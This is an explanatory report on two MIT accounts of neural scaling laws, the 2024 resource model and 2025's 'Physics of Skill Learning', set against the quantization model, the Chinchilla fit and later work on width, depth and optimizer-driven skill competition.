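# The resource model and "Physics of Skill Learning": two MIT accounts of neural scaling

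## Scaling laws and the quantization model of 2023

A neural scaling law is an observed pattern in which a neural network's average error falls along a smooth, predictable curve as the network grows, trains for longer or learns from more data. The curve is a power law, so each tenfold increase in size, for example, reduces the error by the same factor. Developers of large language models use these curves to choose how big a model to train and on how much text. Researchers have not settled why the error follows a power law. Some explanations start from the geometry of the data, and others from the idea that a large task, such as predicting text, is made up of many small ones.

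Two papers by physicists at MIT develop the second idea. *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws* (February 2024), by Jinyeop Song, Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and Jeff Gore, treats a network's neurons as a supply divided among subtasks. *Physics of Skill Learning* (January 2025), by Ziming Liu, Yizhou Liu, Eric Michaud, Gore and Tegmark, models skills competing for each training update. Both papers build on the quantization model, which the same circle of researchers proposed in 2023.

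### Networks, loss and training

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Its width is the number of neurons in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers. The parameters are the network's adjustable numbers, mostly the strengths of the connections between neurons. Since every neuron in one layer typically connects to every neuron in the next, the parameter count grows roughly as the width squared times the depth. Doubling both width and depth gives about eight times as many parameters.

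The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. A confident correct prediction therefore has a loss near zero. Scaling laws describe the average loss over a large body of text.

Training lowers the loss in many small steps. Each step uses a batch of examples to compute the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter showing how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into an update. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to its entry. SignGD uses only the sign of each entry, so it moves every parameter by the same amount. Adam, a very common optimizer,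 rescales each parameter's movement using running averages of recent gradients and of their squares; without the averaging, it becomes SignGD.

### The Chinchilla fit

The benchmark for the later papers comes from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the losses of many language models. The fit goes by the name of their model Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, A and B are constants, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The size exponent is 0.34 and the data exponent is 0.28. A 2024 replication, which Liu and colleagues cite, fitted the original data better with a size exponent of 0.34 and a data exponent of about 0.37.

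Each exponent applies only to its own term. Enlarging the network shrinks A/N^0.34 but not the data term, so the total loss falls more slowly than N^-0.34. The data exponent also serves as a stand-in for the step exponent, the power with which loss falls as training steps increase, because the number of steps is proportional to the number of tokens in a single pass over the data with a fixed batch size.

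### Three hypotheses and the exponents they give

Average loss falls smoothly as models get larger, yet particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), published in the main track of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, offered one mechanism for both observations. The name refers to Max Planck's quanta of energy, not to the low-precision arithmetic that engineers also call quantization. In the paper, a "quantum" is an indivisible piece of knowledge or ability, which this report calls a "skill".

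The first hypothesis is that prediction decomposes into discrete skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. To continue the text "2534 + 7261 =", a model needs arithmetic. To continue a conversation between two physicists, it needs some physics. The second hypothesis is that some skills reduce the loss more than others and that well-trained networks learn them in that order, so a larger network simply gets further down the same list. According to the third, the frequency with which prediction calls on the skills follows a power law. If k is a skill's rank in the list, then

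p_k ∝ k^(-a), with a greater than 1.

(Michaud and colleagues write this exponent as α + 1, so their α is a − 1.)

The derivation needs two simplifications. Each prediction depends on at most one skill, and learning a skill lowers the loss on the examples that need it by the same amount for every skill. Suppose a network has learned the first n. Its reducible loss, meaning the part above the floor, then comes entirely from the skills it lacks, and is proportional to their combined frequency:

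p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ≈ constant × n^(-(a-1))

So the unlearned tail of the list produces a power law without any assumptions about how networks store or acquire skills. The result is fairly robust, since Michaud and colleagues got the same power law with a logarithmic correction when they let the initial loss be higher for rarer skills.

Converting n to a number of parameters requires a further assumption. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, C, a network with N parameters holds about N/C skills, and the size exponent is a − 1.

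For training steps, the model assumes that a skill's learning time is proportional to 1/p_k, since a rarer skill contributes a proportionally weaker gradient. Skill k therefore takes time proportional to k^a to learn. The number of skills learned after S steps is then proportional to S^(1/a), and the step exponent is (a − 1)/a. Repeated training on a fixed dataset gives the same exponent for a different reason. If each skill needs some minimum number of examples, the network learns only the skills that have at least that many in the dataset.

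Setting a = 1.34 reproduces Chinchilla's size exponent of 0.34. Ten times as many parameters then hold ten times as many skills and leave 10^(-0.34), or about 46%, of the reducible loss. The step exponent is 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25, so ten times as many steps bring only about 5.6 times as many skills and leave 56% of the reducible loss. Halving that loss takes nearly eight times the parameters if size is the limit, but about fifteen times the steps if training time is the limit.

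Under these formulas, the step exponent is always smaller than the size exponent because it equals the size exponent divided by a. Chinchilla's original exponents, 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, fit that order. Michaud and colleagues noted in 2023 that the Chinchilla figures were slightly closer to their relation than to the rival rule of equal exponents, but they judged the published exponents as a whole too messy to decide the matter. The refit removes that modest support, because no choice of a can give a size exponent of 0.34 together with a data exponent of 0.37.

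### Multitask sparse parity

To test whether the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task, multitask sparse parity, in which the skills are known. Each input is a string of control bits followed by a string of random task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it selects the subtask. Each subtask has its own small, fixed set of task bits, and the right answer is the parity of those bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are ones and 0 otherwise. The network receives only inputs and answers, so it has to learn which bits matter for each subtask.

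The main experiment used 500 subtasks, 100 task bits and sets of three bits. Subtask frequencies followed a power law with a = 1.4, so the most common subtask was about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and trained with Adam on batches of 20,000 examples.

The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. It generally dropped early for common subtasks and late for rare ones, and the average loss over all 500 fell as a smooth power law. Similarly, when the researchers varied the network's size or the amount of data, the network solved a given subtask only above a certain scale.

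This is a proof of concept, and the choice of task favors a positive result. Someone who knows two of the three relevant bits can still only guess the parity, so the task already has the all-or-nothing property that the first hypothesis proposes.

The measured exponents matched the model less well than the qualitative picture did. For a = 1.4 the model predicts a step exponent of about 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45. Learning time grew as 1/p_k to the power 0.81, so the network learned rare subtasks sooner than the model predicts. Using 0.81 in the derivation raises the predicted step exponent only to about 0.35, which leaves much of the gap unexplained. There are also only 500 subtasks, and this cutoff makes the curve steeper towards the end. The exponents for network size were somewhat below a − 1 for small a and somewhat above it for large a. "The Quantization Model of Neural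 Scaling" suggests that a network's size may affect how well it trains, in addition to its capacity.

### The evidence from language models

The tests on real text date from 2023 and used models that are small by current standards. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven models from Pythia, a suite by the research group EleutherAI, on about 10 million tokens. Across the six smaller models, the mean loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083. They excluded the seventh, which has 6.4 billion parameters, because it did not fit the curve. The 0.083 exponent describes the whole loss, while Chinchilla's 0.34 describes only the size term, separate from the floor E and the data term, so the two are not directly comparable.

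If the quantization model holds, an exponent of 0.083 implies that skill frequencies fall with rank as a power of about −1.08. Nobody had a list of a language model's skills to check this against, so the researchers tried to extract one. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and computed the gradient of the loss on each. Two predictions that rely on the same internal mechanism should have similar gradients, so they used an algorithm to cluster the tokens by gradient similarity. Many clusters made sense to a human reader. For example, one contained tokens that continued a numerical sequence, even though the correct numbers differed.

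Ranked by size, the clusters fell off with a slope of about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. The authors put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with −1.08, but also with any slope from −1.04 to −1.44, which would correspond to size exponents from 0.04 to 0.44. They also ran the method on multitask sparse parity, where the true slope was −1.4, and recovered about −1.1. The clusters are therefore weak evidence for the value of the exponent a. They are better evidence that gradients can group predictions by the kind of knowledge involved.

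The results for individual tokens fit the first hypothesis less well. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, as expected, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues proposed that these tokens draw on many skills at once, and called them "polygenic", a term from genetics. This would reconcile the results with the hypothesis, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a sum of enough small jumps is hard to tell from a smooth curve. Some of the sharp drops could also have been noise, since each model size had only one training run.

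### Weak points and a later use

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" calls the discreteness of everything a model learns probably its riskiest assumption, and grants that an underlying smooth process might be the simpler account. It also treats skills as independent and learned in order of frequency alone, whereas real skills may form a hierarchy in which one depends on another. As part of what the paper describes as one possible mechanism, the derivation assumes that every skill takes the same number of parameters. Extra parameters in this model only add capacity for more skills, though in practice larger networks also learn more efficiently from the same data. The 2024 paper drops the assumption of a fixed number of parameters per skill, and the 2025 paper looks at optimizers and at skills that build on one another.

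Michaud came back to the subject in a 2026 essay, "On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis", published in *Learning Mechanics*. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, draw on its derivation for a practical problem: how loss behaves when computing power is plentiful but fresh text is scarce, so that training passes over the same text many times. With unlimited data, the number of skills learned grows in proportion to N. With an unlimited network, it grows as U^(1/a), where U is the number of distinct tokens. Joining the two limits gives a formula they call the Quanta law:

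L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/a))^(a-1)

The Quanta law puts size and data inside one bracket. Chinchilla's separate terms for them imply that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, and found that extra data helped larger models more. The Quanta law has one fewer constant to fit than the Chinchilla form, yet its typical (root-mean-square) error across the 20 combinations was 0.0125, against 0.0265 for Chinchilla. SoftQ, an extension by Xu and colleagues, adds a constant for how sharply the bottleneck shifts from size to data, and its error was 0.0080. The three laws ranked the same when the researchers fitted them to the first three data budgets and predicted the fourth, and when they used another group's measurements.

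These fits favour the idea that size and data jointly limit a single quantity, but they don't establish whether that quantity is a count of discrete skills. Xu and colleagues note that Merrill and colleagues derived the same scaling properties in 2026 under the name "expressivity-aware scaling laws". The fitted numbers also differ from Chinchilla's. For a network of unlimited size, the reducible loss on the SoftQ curve is proportional to the amount of distinct data raised to the power −0.125. Setting (a − 1)/a equal to 0.125 gives a ≈ 1.14, while Chinchilla's size exponent would require 1.34.

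## The 2024 resource model: neurons divided among subtasks

The resource model also treats a large task as a collection of small ones, but it gives a different account of what extra neurons do. In the quantization model, they only add rarer skills. Song and colleagues assume that a network handles every subtask from the start and becomes gradually more accurate at each one as it grows. Their "resource" is the number of allocated neurons, meaning the neurons that a trained network uses for a given subtask. (The 2025 paper uses the same word for a share of each training update.)

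Song (2024) calls the model phenomenological in *Neural Scaling Laws*, a web page about the project. The model generalizes from regularities that the researchers saw in small networks rather than deriving them from the mechanics of training. The paper on the model appeared at a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

### Three hypotheses

Suppose a network uses n neurons for a subtask. Song and colleagues propose that its loss on that subtask is proportional to 1/n, so twice as many neurons halve the loss. (Here n counts neurons, while N still stands for parameters.) They also propose that widening a network by some factor multiplies every subtask's allocation by the same factor, which they call homogeneous growth. Their third hypothesis is that the subtask losses add up to the loss on the whole task. For two subtasks,

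L = A/n₁ + B/n₂

where A and B depend on how difficult and how important each subtask is. Doubling the width doubles n₁ and n₂, which halves both terms and therefore the total. The same holds for any number of subtasks, so the total loss is proportional to 1/n, with n now counting all the allocated neurons.

The source of improvement therefore differs between the two models. When a network's capacity doubles, its loss on existing skills stays the same in the quantization model, and the gain depends on the frequency exponent a. In the resource model, the loss on every subtask halves, and the frequencies affect only the constants A and B.

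### Experiments on one and two subtasks

In the simplest experiment, Song and colleagues trained a network to compute x² from x. It had a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, far more than the task needs. Training minimized a combination of the error and a penalty on the weights:

task weight × error + 0.0001 × (sum of absolute weights) + 0.0005 × (sum of squared weights)

The penalty pushes weights towards zero if they contribute little, which leaves some neurons idle. Raising the task weight makes accuracy matter more relative to the penalty, so the trained network uses more neurons. The researchers varied the task weight from 1 to 512, with 16 random starting points for each value, and counted a neuron as allocated if its activation varied noticeably across inputs. The error was roughly proportional to 1/n.

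They then tried other simple functions, in networks with one, two and three hidden layers. For most of them, the loss fell faster than 1/n at first and then followed the 1/n law. The function sin²(πx) was an exception.

Song and colleagues found that averaging does not explain their first hypothesis, and they propose no other mechanism. If a network contains k independent copies of the same circuit, each with its own random error, averaging them divides the mean squared error by k. Liu and Tegmark's *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* (2023) had used this argument to explain why the measured exponent for the same x² problem was 1, when an earlier theory predicted 4. Song and colleagues tested it by pairing neurons with the same bias and opposite weights, so that each pair acted as a small x² circuit, and comparing the pairs' errors. Most correlations were close to +1 or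 −1, so the errors were not independent, as the averaging argument requires them to be.

A second experiment combined two subtasks in parallel. The network received two numbers and had to output the square of each, and the researchers gave the two errors different weights, such as 0.75 and 0.25. Each active neuron served only one output, so the network showed no superposition, in which one neuron helps represent several unrelated features. As the overall task weight rose, both groups of neurons grew, but the ratio between their sizes stayed constant, as did the ratio of the two errors. Both ratios depended on the relative weights of the subtasks, which the researchers varied from 0.5 to 0.95 for the first subtask. The combined loss followed the 1/n law.

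The ratio varied more when the second subtask had a very low weight, because that subtask then had only two or four neurons and its allocation could change only in jumps.

### A composed function

Many real tasks have steps that depend on one another. To imitate this, Song and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 30 neurons to compute the distance between two points:

√((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²)

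This calculation splits naturally into finding the sum of squares and then taking its square root. The researchers found neurons in the third layer whose activity correlated strongly with the sum of squares, some positively and some negatively. They concluded that the first three layers probably computed the sum and the last layer took the square root.

The loss fell faster than 1/n at low task weights and followed the 1/n law from a task weight of about 640. The researchers also measured redundancy by counting how many other neurons in the same layer had nearly the same activation pattern. They suggest that new neurons perform new functions in the first phase and mostly duplicate existing ones in the second. On this reading, the resource model applies only to the second phase, when a circuit grows without changing its structure. This is a substantial restriction, because the abrupt appearance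 of new abilities, one of the two observations behind the quantization model, would belong to the first phase.

Adding the losses is also harder to justify for steps in series. An error in the sum of squares passes through the square root and combines with the root's own error. The two losses add only if the errors are independent, and Song and colleagues say they are unsure whether this held in their experiment. They conjecture that losses add for general tasks.

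### Why the allocations might keep a constant ratio

Homogeneous growth follows from the other two hypotheses if training finds the best division of neurons. Take a fixed total n₁ + n₂ and minimize A/n₁ + B/n₂. Moving one neuron from the second subtask to the first lowers the first loss by about A/n₁² and raises the second by about B/n₂². At the best division these amounts are equal, so

n₁/n₂ = √(A/B)

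The ratio is the same in small and large networks because the total number of neurons cancels out. For two equally difficult subtasks with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the ratio is √3, or about 1.73. The more important subtask then has 63% of the neurons, and its error is 58% of the other's.

The argument holds only if every subtask follows the same power law. If the first subtask's loss fell as 1/n₁ and the second's as 1/n₂², the best n₂ would grow only as the 2/3 power of n₁, so the ratio n₂/n₁ would shrink as the network grew. This is why the exceptions and the steep early phases in the experiments matter.

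The 1/n law also needs a network large enough to cover all the subtasks. With many equally difficult subtasks, the best allocation gives each one neurons in proportion to the square root of its frequency. For a = 1.34, the value that matches Chinchilla's size exponent in the quantization model, the rarest subtask gets a whole neuron only if the network has about three neurons per subtask on average. If the list of subtasks never ends, the best allocation leaves a long tail with no neurons. The total loss then falls as n^(-(a-1)), the same power as in the quantization model, even though each subtask with neurons still improves gradually. The 1/n law is therefore a prediction for networks with plenty of neurons for a limited number of subtasks, which describes all the experiments with one or two subtasks.

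### From neurons to language models

Scaling laws for language models use the number of parameters, so Song and colleagues had to convert. Their derivation has four steps:

1. The number of allocated neurons is proportional to the network's width.
2. Developers increase depth in proportion to width.
3. The number of parameters is roughly width² × depth, and so grows as width³.
4. The loss is proportional to 1/n, hence to 1/width, hence to N^(-1/3).

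The predicted size exponent is 1/3, close to Chinchilla's 0.34. The derivation has no adjustable constants, so the researchers could not have tuned it to fit. They call the agreement surprising but warn that it "could be a pure coincidence". Their caution is sensible, because the agreement is on a single number and the derivation contains several assumptions that the experiments did not test.

One of these concerns network size. Every network in the x² experiments had 1,000 hidden neurons. The researchers varied how many of them were worth using, whereas a scaling law describes what happens when the network grows. The two situations are equivalent in theory, because a fixed penalty per neuron makes the best allocations proportional to √A and √B, the same ratio as with a fixed total. But the experiments penalized weights, not neurons, and the idea that training a larger network would lead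 to the best division remains an assumption.

Depth is a bigger problem because a network's total number of neurons is proportional to width × depth. If all these neurons counted, n would grow as width², and the size exponent would be 2/3, twice the observed value. The match with Chinchilla therefore depends on assuming, in the first step, that n grows only with width and extra layers add no useful neurons. But in the composed-function experiment, n in the 1/n law included neurons in all four hidden layers.

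Song and colleagues acknowledge that this is counterintuitive. They conjecture that adding layers doesn't help beyond some critical depth, and that current language models are already past it. If so, developers would do better to widen their models at constant depth. Parameters would then grow only as width², and the size exponent would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. This is the most testable claim in the paper, because developers don't normally scale models this way.

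### Overlapping features

Superposition is common in practical models, and Song and colleagues suggest that their networks may have lacked it because they were large relative to the tasks. In 2025 Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Gore built a theory of scaling that instead assumes superposition, meaning that a language model represents far more features than it has dimensions. A feature is anything the network tracks, such as a concept or a property of a word. Each feature corresponds to a direction in a space with as many dimensions as the model's width.

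A space of m dimensions can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with existing ones. Reading one feature then picks up some interference from others. Two random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and the resulting loss is also proportional to 1/m. According to *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026), the frequencies of the features mainly change the coefficient and leave the exponent unchanged.

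When superposition is weak, the network instead represents only the most frequent features, about one per dimension, and ignores the rest. Its loss comes from the ignored features and falls as m^(-(a-1)), which is the quantization model's formula with width in place of the number of skills. The three authors found strong superposition in four families of open language models, with losses that fit the 1/m law.

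Two incompatible accounts lead to the same dependence of loss on width, so a loss proportional to 1/width in a language model is no evidence that separate groups of neurons serve separate subtasks. The finding of strong superposition counts against that part of the resource model.

Some indirect evidence also counts against homogeneous growth. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted "Rosetta neurons", whose activation patterns recur in independently trained models. In language models from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of Rosetta neurons grew as the total neuron count raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls to about 40% of what it was. Untrained networks showed no such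 trend.

If all allocations grew by the same factor, one might expect Rosetta neurons to keep their share. Dravid and colleagues attribute the decline to competition, in which the most important features come to have largely dedicated neurons while the number of features that share neurons grows faster. But Rosetta neurons aren't the neurons allocated to any particular subtask, so the study doesn't test the hypothesis directly.

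### What extra layers contribute

Ziming Liu and Gore, who helped develop the resource model, later co-wrote *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026), which contradicts the model's critical-depth conjecture. The study tracked the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents each token and that every layer updates. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers changed the hidden state by similarly small amounts for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer made a smaller change, roughly in proportion to 1/depth, and successive changes were only weakly correlated.

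The authors conclude that most layers do similar work and reduce the error by averaging. If each of d layers contributes an independent error proportional to 1/d, the combined error is proportional to 1/√d. Near its minimum, the loss depends on the square of the error, so it is proportional to 1/d, and each added layer lowers it by less than the one before.

The test of this idea used small networks of 6 to 48 layers, trained to imitate a network of 128 layers. When the larger network's layers were unrelated to one another, the loss fell approximately as 1/depth. When its layers were all identical, so that the hidden state changed smoothly, the exponent rose to about 3 after enough training. Data from real language models look more like the first case. About 200 measurements from the Chinchilla experiments gave a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3 and a width exponent of 0.98 ± 0.08.

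Liu and colleagues cite the resource model paper as one source for the idea that averaging produces a power law, although that paper rejected averaging as the explanation of its own x² results. They also acknowledge that they did not derive the separate width and depth terms from first principles, and that another mechanism could produce the same pattern. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) takes up another open question, why the layers behave so similarly.

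### Width and depth combined

Liu and Gore put the two results together. Leaving aside a term for training time, the reducible loss is

c₁/width + c₂/depth

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The number of parameters is about 12 × width² × depth. At a fixed parameter count, making a model 1% wider means making it about 2% shallower, so the width loss falls by 1% and the depth loss rises by 2%. The best shape is the one at which these changes cancel, with a width loss twice the depth loss. Keeping that shape means increasing width and depth by the same factor. Both losses then fall as N^(-1/3), and the size exponent is 1/3, as in the resource model.

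The two accounts thus agree as long as developers scale width and depth together, and Chinchilla's 0.34 cannot decide between them. They differ about models that grow only in width. Take a model at the best shape, with a width loss of 2 and a depth loss of 1:

| Parameters | Width and depth together | Width alone, Liu and Gore | Width alone, 2024 conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
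| 4× | 1.89 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 64× | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.38 |

Quadrupling the parameters by widening alone doubles the width, which halves the width loss but leaves the depth loss at 1. This is only slightly worse than balanced growth. The difference becomes large at 64 times the parameters, because widening can't bring the total loss below the depth loss. Under the 2024 conjecture, widening alone would be better at every size.

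Liu and Gore fitted their formula to three sets of models, first with the exponents fixed at their theoretical values and then with the exponents free. Chinchilla provides the best test of the separate terms. With the exponents free, the fit to 235 data points gave 0.87 ± 0.06 for width and 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth. With the exponents fixed, the depth coefficient was 2.98 ± 0.21, clearly different from zero, which is evidence against the view that these models were past a critical depth. The best width was about 64 times the number of layers, but ratios from about 20 to 180 raised the reducible loss by less than 5%, so a developer could easily miss the effect of shape.

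For Pythia, only the six largest models were used to fit the three constants in the width and depth terms. Liu and Gore accept that this range is too narrow for a firm conclusion. In Farseer, a family of models from another research group, width is exactly proportional to depth, so the data cannot be used to separate the two terms. They can still be used to test the combined size exponent, which was 0.30 ± 0.01 in the free fit.

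Liu and Gore call these values broadly consistent with theirs, but the Farseer figure is about three standard errors below 1/3, and Chinchilla's width exponent is about two standard errors below 1. Using the freely fitted Chinchilla exponents for width and depth in the same best-shape calculation also gives a size exponent of 0.30, while the earlier fit by Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, to much the same Chinchilla data, gives 0.35. The evidence therefore supports an exponent near 1/3 better than one of exactly 1/3.

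*Neural Scaling Universality* is a position paper, and Liu and Gore say their hypothesis still needs fuller verification. They expect the separate terms to add up only for large, well-trained models, and they left out the least-trained Chinchilla and Farseer runs. They also allow that, early in training, exponents may depend on the data's statistics, as in the quantization model, and become fixed only later.

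## The 2025 models: skills competing for each training update

The 2024 model describes networks at the end of training, while *Physics of Skill Learning* describes the order in which a network learns skills during training, and how quickly. Liu and colleagues began by using Adam to train a small network on two unrelated parity tasks with frequencies of 1 and 0.1. If skills were learned independently, as the quantization model assumes, the rarer task should take ten times as long to learn. It took about twice as long, and it began to improve rapidly only once the network had finished learning the more frequent task. The researchers call this the Domino effect.

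"Physics of Skill Learning" explains skill learning as competition between skills for a limited resource. That resource is update share, the part of each training update that serves a given skill. The paper offers three models, each simpler than the one before: the Geometry model, the Resource model and the Domino model. Its Resource model is different from the 2024 resource model, in which the limited resource is allocated neurons.

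### The Geometry model

The values of a network's parameters define a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and training moves that point. In the Geometry model, each skill is a direction in this space. The skill level s_i is the distance that the point has moved in direction i since training began. It starts at 0, and the skill is complete at 1. The loss is the sum of the skills' losses, weighted by their frequencies:

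L = p_1(1 − s_1)² + p_2(1 − s_2)² + …

(A second version uses the kind of loss that language models have.) The model assumes that skills contribute to the loss independently and that each one corresponds to a straight line in parameter space. To support the second assumption, Liu and colleagues cite work on "task arithmetic", in which researchers add and subtract changes to a network's weights to combine or remove abilities.

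When there are at least as many parameters as skills, the model makes all the directions perpendicular, so progress on one skill doesn't change the others. With more skills than parameters, the directions have to overlap, as in superposition. The researchers simulated this case with 10 parameters and up to 100 skills. Some skills never improved, and others ended up worse than random guessing because their directions opposed those of more frequent skills.

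The main simulation had 1,000 parameters and two perpendicular skills, whose frequencies ranged from an equal split to 0.95 and 0.05. Under SGD, the second skill's learning time grew roughly as 1/p_2, the inverse of its frequency. Under SignGD, it levelled off at about twice the first skill's time, however rare the second skill was. Adam fell between the two. The Geometry model therefore doesn't fully explain the Domino effect in the parity network, which was trained with Adam, because the model reliably produces the effect only with SignGD.

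### Why SignGD produces the Domino effect

SGD follows the sum of the two skills' gradients. Since the gradients are perpendicular, neither moves the network in the other's direction. Each skill therefore improves at a rate proportional to p_i(1 − s_i), as it would alone.

SignGD also adds the gradients, but then keeps only the sign of each entry. Suppose that for one parameter the common skill contributes +0.9 and the rare skill −0.1. The sum is +0.8, so the parameter moves up by one full step, just as it would if the rare skill didn't exist. When the common skill's gradient is much larger, it determines the sign for nearly every parameter, and the rare skill makes almost no progress.

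As the common skill nears completion, its gradient shrinks towards zero and the rare skill's gradient starts to determine the signs of the updates. SignGD takes a full step however small the gradient is, so the rare skill, though delayed, now improves as fast as the common one did. Liu and colleagues checked this by counting the parameters whose updates agreed with each skill's gradient. The count for the common skill fell as the count for the rare skill rose.

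They isolated the cause in a smaller example, with four terms standing in for four skills:

L = x₁² + 0.1x₂² + 0.01x₃² + 0.001x₄²

In one version, each x was a separate parameter. In the other, each x was a combination of all four parameters with different plus and minus signs, so every parameter affected every term. SGD behaved the same way in both. SignGD reduced all four terms at the same pace when each had its own parameter, and one after another when they shared parameters. In these models, the Domino effect requires both shared parameters and an optimizer that discards gradient sizes.

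Two other theoretical studies found related behavior. Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, analyzed an early phase in which training favors the majority of the data, whichever minority one considers. Their bounds on how long this phase lasts depend less on the size of the minority for sign descent than for ordinary gradient descent. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that the sign operation in Adam can make learning uneven when the vectors representing different items overlap. This overlap plays a role similar to that of the shared parameters in the four-term example.

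### The Resource model

The Resource model drops the directions and keeps only u_i = 1 − s_i, the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn. The strength of a skill's gradient is p_i u_i, and its update share is that strength divided by the total:

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (p_1u_1 + p_2u_2 + … + p_nu_n + N0)

Here n is the number of skills and η is an effective learning rate. The constant N0 sets the wasted share of each update, which serves no skill. Some of this waste occurs because a finite step size makes finished skills bounce around their targets, which uses up part of the update. In the simulations, N0 rose with the learning rate and gradient noise, and fell with larger batches.

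Dividing the equation by p_i u_i leaves a right-hand side that is the same for every skill. All the u_i start at 1, so at every later moment

u_1^(1/p_1) = u_2^(1/p_2) = … = C

where C falls from 1 towards 0. If one skill is twice as frequent as another, for instance, its unlearned part is always the square of the other's. Liu and colleagues found that the Geometry model approximately obeys this rule, except for very rare skills. The rule is not evidence of competition, however. Under SGD, each u_i decays exponentially at a rate proportional to p_i, which gives the same relation. Competition changes only how quickly C falls.

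Substituting u_i = C^(p_i) into the equation and integrating gives the learning time:

ηt = (1 − u_1) + (1 − u_2) + … + (1 − u_n) + N0 ln(1/C)

All terms except the last add up to the total amount the network has learned, and the last term is the wasted time. If N0 is zero, the update shares add up to 1 and total skill rises at the constant rate η.

Suppose two skills have frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 and there is no waste. When the common skill reaches 90%, u_1 is 0.1 and the rule above gives u_2 as about 0.77. The network has learned 0.90 + 0.23 = 1.13 skills, so the time is 1.13/η. When the rare skill reaches 90%, the common one is essentially complete, so the time is 1.90/η. The ratio of the two times is 1.7, whereas independent learning would give 9. Waste raises the ratio. With N0 = 0.1, the times are 1.38/η and 4.20/η, a ratio of 3.0, and the ratio approaches 9 as N0 grows.

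Waste matters most for rare skills. When skill k is 90% learned, ln(1/C) equals 2.3/p_k, so the time lost to waste is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. If the list of skills is long enough and their frequencies follow a power law, any N0 above zero therefore makes learning time grow as 1/p_k, as in the quantization model.

The equation also shows why the Domino effect is seldom clear-cut. When Liu and colleagues gave the Geometry model between two and ten skills with power-law frequencies, it learned them in order of frequency. But a skill was clearly held back until another was learned only among the first few skills, and only when the frequency exponent a was large. Further down the list, neighboring skills have almost the same frequency, so the model learns them almost together. With a = 1.34, the skill of rank 101 is 89.7% learned when the skill of rank 100 reaches 90%.

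The Resource model's curves closely match those of the Geometry model, but the researchers chose N0 to make them match. The same value of N0 still worked when they raised a from 2 to 4, went from 10 skills to 100, or replaced the power law with an exponential distribution, which is a success for such a simple equation. However, this tests one toy model against another, so it provides little evidence about whether either describes a trained network.

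### The Domino model and separate modules

The Domino model is the limit in which each skill is far more frequent than the next and none of the update is wasted. The first skill receives the whole update until it is learned, which takes time 1/η. The second then receives the whole update for the same length of time, and so on, so learning n skills takes n/η.

Liu and colleagues use this model to argue that a network would learn faster if each skill had its own parameters. SignGD moves every parameter by the same amount, so the length of an update is proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. Suppose there are D parameters:

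- In an ordinary network, each skill in turn uses all D parameters and takes a time proportional to 1/√D. All n skills take n/√D.
- In a network with n separate modules, each skill has only D/n parameters and takes a time proportional to √n/√D. But the modules learn simultaneously, so this is also the total.

The modular network learns n skills √n times faster than an ordinary network. If an ordinary network needs 100 units of time for 100 skills, the modular one needs 10. Geometrically, learning all the skills means going from one corner of an n-dimensional cube, with one axis per skill, to the opposite corner. An ordinary network in the Domino model travels along n edges, a distance of n, while a modular network takes the diagonal, whose length is √n.

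The advantage of modularity comes late in training. In simulations of the Geometry model with 1,000 skills, modular versions had a higher loss at first, because the ordinary versions put most of each update into the frequent skills, where learning reduces the loss most. The modular versions overtook them later, when only the less frequent skills remained to be learned.

The researchers also tried the idea on real networks, training them to compute x² and y² from x and y, where x varied in every example but y was zero 99% of the time. They counted a task as learned when its mean squared error fell below 0.001, and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. In an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, y² took at least twice as long to learn as x² for almost every seed. They then split the network into two unconnected halves, one for each variable. For most seeds the two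 tasks now took about the same time, although y² was somewhat more likely to take much longer.

This supports the claim that separate parameters remove the delay. But the experiment has only two skills, so it can't show whether the gain grows as √n. The threshold may also have been easy to meet for the rare task, since a network that always outputs zero for y² has a mean squared error of only 0.002 over all the examples.

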